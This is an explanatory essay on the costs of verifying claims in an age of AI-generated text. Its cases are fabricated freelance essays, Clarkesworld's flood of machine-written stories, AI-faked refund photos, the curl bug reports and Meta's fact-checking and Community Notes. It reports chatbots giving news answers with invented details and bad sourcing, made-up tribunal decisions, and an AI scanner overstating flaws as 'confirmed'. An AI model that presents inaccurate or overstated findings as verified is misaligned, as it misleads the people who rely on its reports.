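Checking that a person exists is less clear-cut than checking that a book does. A published novel appears in catalogues, but an honest article about a parent or a teenage patient may quote someone with no online presence. Furedi thinks Blanchard could get away with opinion pieces or personal essays, whereas "You can't make up a place". Sophia Epstein, who edited the magazine of the technology publication Digital Frontier, found human stories so hard to judge from a pitch that she began asking writers for identification from their interviewees. The writer, who already has the contacts, does this work, but private people are asked to hand over documents, and some will refuse to talk.

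These are rough estimates of how long each check takes.

| Check | Time by hand | Who finally made it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the 15 recommended books exist? | 15 minutes | A podcaster and a novelist |
| Does a quotation appear in the interview cited? | 5 to 10 minutes each | A subscriber |
| Did a named expert say this? | One email and a day's wait | A subscriber and reporters elsewhere |
| Does Gravemont exist? | A few minutes | An editor receiving the pitch |
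| Do the people in the Wired story exist? | An hour or two | Wired's research desk, after publication |

An hour or two of checking is a small part of the cost of a long feature. Wired's fees for these start at about $2,500, though this story may have earned less. The same checking is a much larger share of the cost of a personal essay. Business Insider reportedly pays $230 for a commission, and Naked Politics, a British site for young people, paid Blanchard £75. An hour's checking at £25 would have raised the cost of that article by a third. Banseka Kayembe, who runs the site, told Tobitt that small outlets' limited resources make such checks harder. For a fabricator, one $230 sale would pay for 460 generated pitches if each cost 50 cents.

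Business Insider later deleted at least 34 articles under 13 bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. In a memo published by Roush (2025), in *Business Insider EIC*, editor in chief Jamie Heller told staff that the additional articles removed were all first-person essays and that the site had strengthened its verification. When Washington Post reporters tried to reach the writers, they got denials and contradictory explanations. Most of the names had little presence online, but one belonged to someone with books on sale and a Wikipedia article (Roush (2025), in *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines*), so an editor who only searched for that name would have been reassured.

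### Clarkesworld and the open door

Clarkesworld, an online science fiction magazine, accepts stories from anyone and pays 12 cents a word for 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $120 to $2,640 a story. It normally received about 1,100 submissions a month, but in February 2023 it also received more than 500 machine-written ones, according to the Chicago Review of Books (2024). The editor, Neil Clarke, was banning the people who sent them, and by February 20 their submissions made up 38% of the month's total (Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*). Clarke then closed submissions.

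Fiction is supposed to be invented, so Clarke had to find out whether a person had written each story, which he couldn't look up in a catalogue. He has said that no AI detector could sort the submissions reliably, so someone had to read them all. The stories were bad, and he told Fortune (2023) that the people sending them had "absolutely no hope" of a sale. If he was right, the submitters were losing money even at 50 cents a story, and better checking would not have deterred them. Clarke blamed websites and channels that promote writing as a quick way to earn money, and he noticed that magazines with high pay and no closing date suffered most. Submissions to Asimov's Science Fiction, another leading magazine, rose from about 700 a month to 1,088.

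Clarkesworld could not stay closed for long because it keeps few stories in reserve, Clarke told MetaStellar. It reopened, kept banning people and stopped trying to settle doubtful cases. In 2025 it received 14,805 submissions, about 1,233 a month, Clarke reports in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026). That was roughly 130 a month more than the year before, not counting the stories that led to bans. Submissions that he suspected of AI help or machine translation also rose by roughly 130 a month, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. When he can't be sure, he quickly rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny in future.

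This rule saves him time. At five minutes each, 130 extra stories take about 11 hours a month, compared with 130 hours if he investigated each one for an hour. But honest writers whose prose looks suspicious lose the sale, are already flagged when they next submit, and may never learn why. Authors who write in another language and translate with software are especially at risk. Beginners are also at a disadvantage because they have no earlier books for an editor to compare with a doubtful page.

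Other magazines have restricted submissions further. *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* temporarily closed its online submissions, and some editors turned to writers they already knew, such as friends from their degree courses, according to the small press Wildhouse Publishing. Relying on known writers takes an editor almost no effort, but it shuts out the people open submissions exist to find. *Strange Horizons*, another science fiction magazine, decided to continue much as before and has never asked a writer for proof. Its editors worry about mistaking a machine's story for a person's, and also about falsely accusing writers, who would have no good answer to "How do you prove you didn't?"

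### AI on the reporter's side

AI can also make reporters' checking faster. Beres and Warzel report that Zach Seward, who directs AI work in the newsroom of The New York Times, says his paper uses it to go through websites and data sets for reporters. He also calls AI little more than a "parlor trick" unless skilled reporters or programmers are using it. This is one editor's account, and it doesn't include the hours saved. The best cost figure comes from the test by Huang and colleagues described earlier, in which an AI agent with web search checked a news article for about 18 cents.

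Such a tool is unusually well suited to the checks that failed in 2025. Suppose the summer guide contained 60 books, names and quotations, and a person could look up each one in five minutes, or all of them in five hours. If software found solid evidence for 45 of them, a person could check the other 15 in an hour and a quarter. This saves time only if the software reports a failed search as a failure and someone runs it, and nobody at the Sun-Times had the job of checking inserts.

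Searching for the officiant, the couples and the venue is more useful than running an AI detector, because it checks whether the story is true. Detectors assess only how a text was written, and the two that Wired used got that wrong.

### Answers that only one reader sees

Many people now get news from chatbots, with no editor checking the answers before they read them. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a test of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

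They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions. A fifth had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. An earlier BBC test, published that February, had found significant problems in 51% of answers, but it covered only the BBC's own journalism, so the two figures can't be compared to show a trend. Stronger models have since replaced those used in both tests, and the rates may be quite different now.

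At the 2025 rate, someone who asked five news questions a week would get about one answer with a major error. They would have to check all five to find it, which would take 20 minutes a week at four minutes each. Bad sourcing makes checking slower, because the quickest check is to open the cited article.

A newspaper's mistake also reaches thousands of people at once. A podcaster could expose the reading list because everyone with the Sunday paper had the same page, and the newspaper could then correct it for all of them. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person who asks, so when a reader catches an error, usually only that reader learns of it.

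## Small businesses and the curl software project

Like a chatbot's answer, a refund claim usually has only one reader, the seller deciding whether to pay. In November 2025 an online seafood seller surnamed Gao, in China's Jiangsu province, sent a customer eight live crabs. The next day the customer claimed that six had arrived dead and sent photos and videos. Gao refunded 195 yuan ($27), according to Li's *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (2025).

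Gao then noticed that the photos and the videos showed different numbers of male and female crabs, and said so online. The police investigated and found that the buyer had faked the evidence with AI. They detained the buyer for eight days and recovered the refund, according to China Daily (2025). Settling the $27 claim took both the seller's knowledge of crabs and police time.

Other Chinese sellers described similar claims around the Double 11 shopping festival that month. Lu, of the South China Morning Post, reports that some buyers photographed fruit they had received and asked AI to make it look mouldy, and that one sent a picture of a rusty electric toothbrush. A ceramic mug seller who received a photo of a mug covered in web-like cracks asked the buyer for a video, and the buyer withdrew the claim at once. The seller later ran the photo through an AI detector, which gave a 92% probability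 that it was artificial (NDTV). The makers of such tools want users to trust their scores, but the seller had not needed one to resolve this claim.

Nobody has a good count of these claims. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026), an incident monitor entry, describes a surge, but its summary, marked as AI-generated, gives no number. Most of the evidence comes from sellers, who have an interest in calling a disputed claim a fraud. Refund fraud also predates AI tools. NDTV's *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds* reports that Chinese sellers have long complained of "sheep shearers", who find fault with cheap goods to get their money back and keep the goods. Some sellers also use AI to invent models, backgrounds and even products.

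### When a check is worth making

Checking claims is worthwhile when the share that are fraudulent, multiplied by the loss on each fraudulent claim, exceeds the cost of a check. For a $30 order, a $20 check pays off only if more than two in three claims are fraudulent, while a $2 check pays off if more than one in fifteen are.

| Item | Possible loss | Checking cost | Fraudulent share at which checking pays |
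|---|---|---|---|
| Refund claim | $30 | $20 | 2 in 3 |
| Refund claim | $30 | $2 | 1 in 15 |
| Refund claim | $300 | $20 | 1 in 15 |
| Invoice | $1,000 | $10 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose a shop gets 100 claims of $30 each and ten are fraudulent. Paying them all without checking costs the shop $300 in fraud. Checking them all costs $2,000 at $20 per check, or $200 at $2 per check. If a check costs $20, the shop should therefore pay every claim unchecked.

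This assumes that the check is always right. If the $2 check catches only eight of the ten frauds, the shop spends $200 to save $240. If it also wrongly refuses one honest claim in 50, and the shop loses $50 of future profit from each of those customers, the mistakes cost $90 and the shop would have done better not to check.

The calculation also does not account for how fraud may change over time. People who cheat tell each other which shops pay without asking questions, so the share of fraudulent claims at a shop that never checks may rise until checking is worth the cost. Here too, checking is partly a public good, since Gao's complaint probably protected other sellers from the same buyer.

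### How a platform gets to $2

A checking tool with a fixed price costs less per item when there are more items to check. A platform with 100,000 claims a year can run a $150,000 system for $1.50 a claim, plus 50 cents a claim for a person to look at the few doubtful ones. A shop owner with 50 claims a year checks them by hand, which costs $20 a claim for 40 minutes of work at $30 an hour.

Platforms can also compare a buyer's refund claims across shops. A seller who receives one report of dead crabs may think the buyer was unlucky, without knowing that the same buyer sent similar reports to five other sellers that month. Taobao and Tmall, the Alibaba group's two big shopping sites, now score buyers on their purchase history, refund patterns and feedback from sellers, according to NDTV. A computer can look up a score almost instantly, with little need to examine the photo.

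But the seller pays for the refund, so the platform has less reason than the seller to check. Sellers told NDTV that platforms often side with buyers. A commentator named Zhao told China Daily that platforms don't have to verify buyers' evidence thoroughly, since they know little about the transaction, but should warn merchants when a picture shows clear signs of AI. In April 2025 Chinese platforms dropped the "refund only" option, which had let buyers get their money back without returning the goods. When returns are required, a dishonest buyer has to give up the goods and take the trouble to send them back, and the seller can inspect them, but this doesn't help with live crabs.

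A lone shop can sometimes get close to $2 by making the buyer do the work, as the mug seller did with one message. The Montana judge's order to attach a printed copy of every case used the same idea. But Gao's buyer sent fake videos, so a plain video no longer proves much. Zhao recommends asking for several specific actions, which might mean turning over each crab next to a note with the order number. An honest buyer then spends ten minutes proving a true complaint, and the method will fail once AI can cheaply produce a video of whatever actions the seller requests.

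Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI-generated content to carry both a visible and a hidden mark. Software can read the hidden mark at almost no cost, but someone who means to deceive can crop out the visible mark and remove the hidden one by photographing the screen.

### Invoices, reputations and a chatbot's advice

It is easier to decide whether to check an invoice because the sums are larger. If a known supplier's invoice arrives with a new bank account number, the owner can ring the supplier on the old phone number. If the call costs $10, checking $1,000 invoices pays for itself when one in 100 is false. Many firms evidently don't call. In 2024 the FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $2.77 billion, or $129,000 a complaint. In this type of fraud, someone poses as a supplier or a boss to divert a payment. The figures cover firms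 of every size and don't show how often the fraudster used AI.

A firm's reputation is harder to defend. Deanna Newman runs a small jewellery business in Ontario called C'est la vie. A company operating out of China, which pretended to be a jeweller in Birmingham, began selling under the same name, and its customers now ring Newman to complain, according to the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*. They have no easy way to tell the two businesses apart. The BBC had found such companies using AI-generated images to sell poor-quality goods.

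Fake reviews put the owner in much the same position. The owner can search the order book for a reviewer's name in a minute, but many reviewers use nicknames. Only the website that hosts the review can remove it. The United States has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, since October 2024, but someone still has to show that a particular review is fake.

Small firms also rely on AI output for tax questions, contracts and letters to officials, and many have no expert to check it. In 2023 Felicity Harber, who had sold a property without telling the British tax authority about the gain, appealed against a penalty of about £3,265. She gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions that supported her case, none of which existed. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this or how to check, but she lost the appeal. Harber was an individual taxpayer, but a sole trader without an accountant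 is no better able to check such output.

Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a supply contract, and one such draft in 20 has a flaw that costs $5,000. The expected loss is $250, so a lawyer's review is worth buying at $150 but not at $400. The freelance lawyer mentioned earlier charged $150 to review an immigration petition. In practice the owner doesn't know whether one draft in 20 or one in 200 is flawed, and may not discover a flaw until the supplier stops delivering.

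### What insurance covers

Insurance is poorly suited to most of these losses. A $27 refund is far below any deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. American property policies commonly exclude goods that the owner was tricked into handing over. A crime or cyber insurance policy may cover a diverted payment, though often up to a lower limit than the rest of the policy.

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or harms them in certain ways through its advertising. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove this cover when the harm arises from generative AI. A narrower version removes only the cover for advertising and similar claims, such as a claim that an AI-written advertisement libels a competitor. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, drafted a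 broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. A claim from a client who lost money on bad AI-written advice would normally fall under a professional policy.

Because the clauses are optional, neighboring shops can have different cover, and each owner has to read the policy's attachments to know what is covered. Insurers have a reason to exclude risks they can't measure, and finding out how carefully a café uses a chatbot could cost more than the café's premium. The exclusion leaves the café to pay for its own unchecked errors, which gives it a reason to check but doesn't make checking cheaper.

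### Seven people and a reward

The curl project pays no refunds, but like the lone shop, it receives claims from strangers, and a handful of people have to find out which are true. curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and other software uses its library, libcurl, to do the same. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish developer who has led the project for almost thirty years, estimates that curl runs in thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. No company owns curl, but some pay for support, which allows Stenberg to work on it full time.

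In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. HackerOne, a platform that specialises in such reports, handled them, and the Internet Bug Bounty programme funded the payments. The bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each, according to the January 2026 post on Stenberg's blog (daniel.haxx.se, *Tag Archives*) that announced the end of the scheme.

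By July 2025, the checking had become hard to bear. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg writes that three or four of the security team's seven members check each report. Each spends perhaps 30 minutes on it, and sometimes as much as three hours, so a report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. About a fifth of that year's reports were what he calls AI slop, meaning worthless text from a chatbot. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

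When 15% of reports described real flaws, the team spent 10 to 80 hours examining about seven reports to find one. At 5%, it spent 30 to 240 hours examining 20. Some of Stenberg's colleagues have about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report can use up that time. Eight reports arrived in the week before the post.

Producing a report with a chatbot cost a few cents. With an average reward of $1,150, even a one-in-200 chance of being paid was worth nearly $6. Yet Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent in these reports sincerely believed they were helping. They had asked a chatbot to find a flaw and couldn't judge its answer.

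Stenberg tried several simple defences, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, which reported on one of his talks. A form asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users opened new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming people helped a little. He also considered a submission fee, refundable for good reports, but decided against it because international payments and disputed charges would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

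Stenberg suspected that the reward itself attracted much of the junk, but HackerOne's data don't fully support this. Over the same year, reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, free software projects that also paid rewards, stayed flat or fell slightly. He left open the question of why curl had it worse.

### After the reward ended

curl stopped paying on January 31, 2026, and moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. In his weekly email of February 12, Stenberg wrote that fewer reports were coming in, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. Later that month he described the inflow as having dried up substantially. He couldn't tell how much of this was due to the missing money and how much to the new address. GitHub turned out to lack features the team needed, so from March 1 reports went back to HackerOne, without a reward.

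The number of reports then rose to a record, and most of them were good. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, the same share as in 2024. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | less than half the 2025 rate | above 15% |
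| 2025 | about half the spring 2026 rate | under 5% |
| February 2026, first month without a reward | fewer than before | not given |
| Spring 2026 | more than one a day | 15–16% |
| July 2026 | intake closed | none |
| First week of August 2026 | seven | one report |
| November 2026, one AI company's scan | 45 in one email | 11% |

Dropping the reward may explain the quiet February, but it can't explain much of what followed. People sent more reports than before, even though curl no longer offered a reward. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. The poll was informal, but those projects had not all just cancelled a bounty. The more likely cause is that AI models had become good at finding flaws in code.

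### Good reports also take time

If each report takes the team four hours in all, a figure within Stenberg's range, the team spent about 14 hours a week checking reports in 2025, when three or four arrived each week. Only 5% found a real flaw, so the team spent 80 hours for each one. In spring 2026, seven reports arrived each week and 15% found a real flaw, so checking took 28 hours a week, or about 27 hours per real flaw. The time spent per real flaw fell by two thirds, while the weekly total doubled.

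Reports of real flaws also create repair work, unlike false ones. In a May post called "The pressure", Stenberg describes what a real vulnerability requires. He verifies the claim, judges its severity, writes a fix, finds out when the flaw entered the code, and writes a public advisory, all while corresponding with the person who found it. About 43% of reports in 2026 have described an ordinary bug, which also needs fixing. Together with the real vulnerabilities, nearly six in ten reports identify something to repair.

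AI has made one part of the checking easier. A good report now usually comes with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, which the team can run to see whether the fault is real. Writing one used to be one of the harder parts of reporting a fault, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer doesn't show whether the fault matters, though. Many of the newer reports depend on combinations of options that no real application would use, and AI models are poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Stenberg adds that human reporters are too. The reports are also repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, so he asks for a first paragraph written by a person.

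In May, the first scan of curl by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the team had cut these to one, of low severity, according to a post by Stenberg in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives*. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty other bugs, with almost no false alarms. The model was nearly always right about whether the code misbehaved, and the team spent its time deciding whether the misbehaviour could harm anyone.

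Disputes over that last judgment can continue after the bug is fixed. Software vulnerabilities get a public number, called a CVE, and curl assigns its own. In December 2025 the team fixed a fault that could arise only with a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, and decided that it needed no CVE. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, the American nonprofit that helps run the numbering system. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, got much the same answer each time, and ruled for curl on June 24. Another reason Stenberg resists such requests is that every CVE creates work for security teams around the world, who have to update their copies of curl.

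### A month without reports

By late May Stenberg was spending nearly all his days on security reports, on top of a working week he already estimated at 50 hours. His wife had raised concerns about his workload for the first time. He asked companies that use curl to help pay for more developers. The project then stopped accepting security reports for all of July, except from customers with support contracts, and called this the "summer of bliss".

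Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, calls the decision possibly the project's best in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to reviewing other people's improvements, which the reports had left them too little time to do. He had promised that paying customers would still get help, which might have given worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did. He concludes that they weren't worried, though they may also have assumed that curl would go on fixing flaws whether or not they paid, as it always has.

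The team expected a backlog in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a real flaw of low severity, according to Stenberg's email of August 8. A week later reports were still few, and the project banned one person whose AI had badly misled him (Stenberg). It isn't clear what happened to July's missing reports. Some finders may have lost interest, and some flaws they would have reported may still be in curl, where they could harm users who can't see them.

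The quiet ended on September 15, when Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which the company's scanning service had helped to find. If a program using curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could in rare conditions run its own code on the user's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It came out on October 14 with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. Filtering out AI-written text would not have been worth missing that report. Stenberg tells people who advise him to ignore everything made with AI that doing so would leave users exposed.

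Since October 26 the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help judge and fix them. More than 90% of reports in recent years have been below high severity. "We aim to not drown", Stenberg wrote. He concedes that the change doesn't reduce the work per report and only spreads it over more people, if they volunteer. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to use a known flaw before curl ships the fix. Some of the burden has therefore moved from seven people to everyone who runs curl.

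The largest batch came from a service the project had chosen to join. On November 5 Anthropic's scanner sent an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five of the 45 were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described. The 11% share that were real vulnerabilities isn't quite comparable with the spring's 15–16%, because the team has since become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

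Anthropic pays for the scanning, and curl's maintainers check the results. Checking the 45 findings would take 180 hours at four hours each. The company gets a public demonstration of its product, and the maintainers learn of 41 real faults, most of which no user had run into. By late November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had found in almost seven years. Eleven of the faults from the scan were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about it, and he was considering leaving the service if the next batches were as trivial.

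## Fact-checking networks and the platforms that paid them

curl's seven maintainers check security reports so that the people who run curl don't have to. Fact-checking organisations do much the same for public claims. One team finds out whether a photograph or a statistic is genuine and publishes the answer, which anyone can then use for free. It is a clear example of shared checking, and since 2016 a single company, Meta, has paid for a large part of it.

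### From a claim to a label

A fact-checker picks a claim that evidence can settle, such as a number in a speech or the caption on a photograph, and traces it to whoever made it first. To check it, they may read official statistics, find the original photograph or phone the person who made the claim. The finished article repeats the claim, gives a verdict and lists the sources. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) point out in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that such an article is usually self-contained and dated, so people who never saw the original post can use it.

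Many of these organisations have signed the Code of Principles of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which is part of the Poynter Institute. The code requires them to disclose their goals, methods, funders, owners and contact details, and to say how they correct mistakes. They must also document each check well enough for someone else to repeat it, according to the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*.

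Meta, then called Facebook, began working with fact-checkers in December 2016. Its partners look for posts that are "timely, trending and consequential" and rate them, for example as false, altered or partly false. Meta then puts a notice on the post and tells the person who posted it. It may also show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse it as an advertisement. Users can appeal. Opinions and politicians' own speech are exempt. This account comes from *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions.

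Software then looks for other posts making the same claim and labels them too. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) counts 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union that received a fact-check label in 2025.

This copying makes an expensive check affordable. Fact-checkers published about 38,000 articles with a common search tag in the first five months of 2025 (Ryan, 2025, *2025 census*). That is a rate of about 200 a year for each of the 443 projects in that count, or somewhat more, since not every project uses the tag. If a typical project has an annual budget of $250,000, which is a guess, each check costs about $1,200. That comes to $120 a post if software attaches the check to ten posts, and $1.20 a post if it finds 1,000 copies.

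### A free product with few buyers

From February 3 to 15, 2026, the IFCN surveyed every organisation that had signed its code, asking about the previous year. It got answers from 141 of them (77.5%), in 71 countries, though a few skipped some questions.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
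| Average share from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Organisations facing legal action over their work | 16.4% | 20.4% |

In all, 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. "Vulnerable" meant still operating but with a structural weakness, such as a single funder or short-term grants. One source supplied at least half of the income for 56.9% of them. Yet 62% said their audience had grown, and 96.4% had no paywall on any of their fact checks.

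The 11 revenue shares for 2025 add up to 128%, and the three in the table for 2024 alone add up to 103%, so they can't all be averages over the same organisations. Perhaps each share leaves out organisations that received nothing from that source. Scaling the 2025 figures down to 100% would put Meta's share at about 27%. The direction of change is still believable, since fewer organisations took part in Meta's programme than a year before. The survey also leaves out organisations that had closed, so it probably understates the damage.

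The *2026 census* from the Reporters' Lab at Duke University (Ryan, 2026) lists 437 active fact-checking projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, the first time in the lab's count that closures had outnumbered openings three to one. Logically Facts, an Irish operation, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when its writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

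The number of projects has fallen only 6% from its peak and is still more than twice what it was at the end of 2016. But a project with three staff counts the same as one with 30. The Dispatch, a conservative American site, promised in 2025 to carry on without Meta's money because "the truth matters". It has updated its fact-check section only once since October 2025, although its editor says it has published fact-checks in other articles and hopes to restart the section.

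Fact checks are close to a pure public good. Suppose a fact check that costs $1,200 saves 20,000 readers an average of 25 cents' worth of trouble each. It is worth $5,000 to them, but few will pay because they can read it for free. A paywall would raise some money but keep out most of the people who had believed the claim. A platform is one of the few users large enough to pay for the whole check, since it can attach the result to thousands of posts. When the platform stops paying, the fact-checker loses that buyer, even though the check costs just as much to produce and is worth just as much to readers.

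AI companies also make heavy use of fact-checks, but few pay for them. Only 2.9% of the surveyed organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company, while 62.8% let AI companies' software copy their websites. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the IFCN, told its 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models (Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Readers who get a verdict from a chatbot may never visit the fact-checker's site.

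Some fact-checkers are looking for customers with more specific needs. Peter Erdelyi, a media executive in Budapest, told the same conference that they could monitor misinformation for insurers, write guides for pharmacists or train staff at clinics. Only two or three of the 20 organisations he has studied survive on donations alone. Sales to pharmacists pay for checks on medicines, but checks on elections need another source of funding.

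In Mongolia, Dulamkhorloo Baatar's fact-checking centre relied mainly on Meta for funding. After Meta pulled back, the centre turned to government bodies and private companies, and worked with the police against online scams, according to Francisco (2026), in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*. Baatar says the centre guards its editorial independence, though that may be harder when it has to check claims made by the police.

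### Why Meta stopped paying in the United States

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end the American programme and let users write corrections instead. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said that governments and established media had pushed for increasing censorship, and that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. He also said that Meta had made "too many mistakes" in applying its rules.

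The announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) reports that Republicans had long accused technology companies of suppressing conservative speech, and that Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with life in prison. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, calls the decision a "sop to the Trump administration". Mantzarlis used to run the IFCN, so he isn't neutral, but the timing makes his reading plausible. Zuckerberg may also have meant what he said.

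Holan says fact-checkers were accused of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan", and that fact-checking is not censorship. The programme's design partly supports the second point, because fact-checkers supplied a rating and Meta decided how far to hide the post and which other posts its software would treat as copies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, but described fact-checking as one of the tools that can counter misinformation without censorship (EFF (2025)).

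The evidence on whether fact-checkers are biased is best for the question of whether their verdicts are slanted. If they were, politically balanced groups of ordinary people should often reach different verdicts. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which small balanced crowds judged as accurately as professionals, and in which user-written corrections agreed with fact-checkers far more often than not.

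The second question is which claims fact-checkers choose. A team that checks 200 claims a year skips nearly everything politicians say, so it could rate every claim it checks correctly and still choose mostly one party's claims. Counting verdicts by party doesn't show whether the selection is biased, because a fair checker would also give more bad ratings to a party whose politicians say more false things.

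Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026 at lower funding, according to press reports that the Oversight Board cites. In September 2026, Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries. It wants the notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026). It has also suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end, according to *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (Bell, 2026). The Oversight Board (2026) responded by urging Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

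### How Community Notes works

Community Notes started at Twitter, now X, under the name Birdwatch, and Meta built its own version from X's public code. A volunteer writes a short note on a misleading post. Other volunteers rate it, and the platform publishes it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X's software works out who disagrees with whom from past ratings alone. Laprevotte gives the formula:

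predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for the split and the note's helpfulness stays low. If both camps like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so helpfulness rises. X publishes a note if its helpfulness reaches 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further tests.

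The software also treats each note as if it had started with about nine ratings of zero, which protects against a few friends voting a note through. A note that raters score 0.6 higher, on average, than the rest of the formula predicts needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one they score 0.5 higher needs 36.

Many notes never get enough ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that had failed only on helpfulness and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day. X publishes about 9% of notes, and Meta reported in September 2025 that it published about 6%.

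X has let AI programs submit notes since July 2025, which gives raters more to review. Mündges reports that eight AI contributors wrote just over half of all the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. In one field test, raters preferred AI notes to human notes on the same posts. But people still decide which notes appear, and Arora and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck has moved from writing notes to rating them. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not plan to accept AI note writers.

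The checking costs the platforms little because volunteers do it. If a note takes 20 minutes to write and 30 people spend a minute each rating it (both times are guesses), each note X publishes takes about nine hours of unpaid work, because X publishes one in every 11 written. Two researchers told the Oversight Board that this work is "data labor" that benefits the platforms.

### Speed and coverage

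Volunteers are faster than professionals, though still slow next to a viral post.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| X, first helpful note, median | 15.3 hours |
| X, display of a note, median | 18.1 hours |
| X, publication of a note, average | 26 hours |
| X, first helpful note, average | 65.7 hours |
| Professional fact check, 2022 US midterm elections, median | 4 days |

The two figures for first helpful notes come from *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). A few very late notes pull its average far above its median. The professional figure is measured from when a false story first appeared, not from a single post, so it isn't strictly comparable. Writing notes faster would remove only part of the delay. For notes on health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found a median of six to seven hours before anyone wrote a note and another six to seven before raters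 reached a verdict.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the support for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the support for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have added 35,945 published notes, which raters judged about as good as the notes that only X's rule published. For notes that both rules published, it would have published them a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

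Coverage is harder to compare. Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025, and on 20.5% of the posts it had debunked on X. Meta replied that its system is new and that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-check labels did under the old American programme. Both accounts can be true if volunteers mostly correct posts other than those AFP debunked. Holan worries that the most polarising claims go without notes, which is likely when opposing camps must agree on a note.

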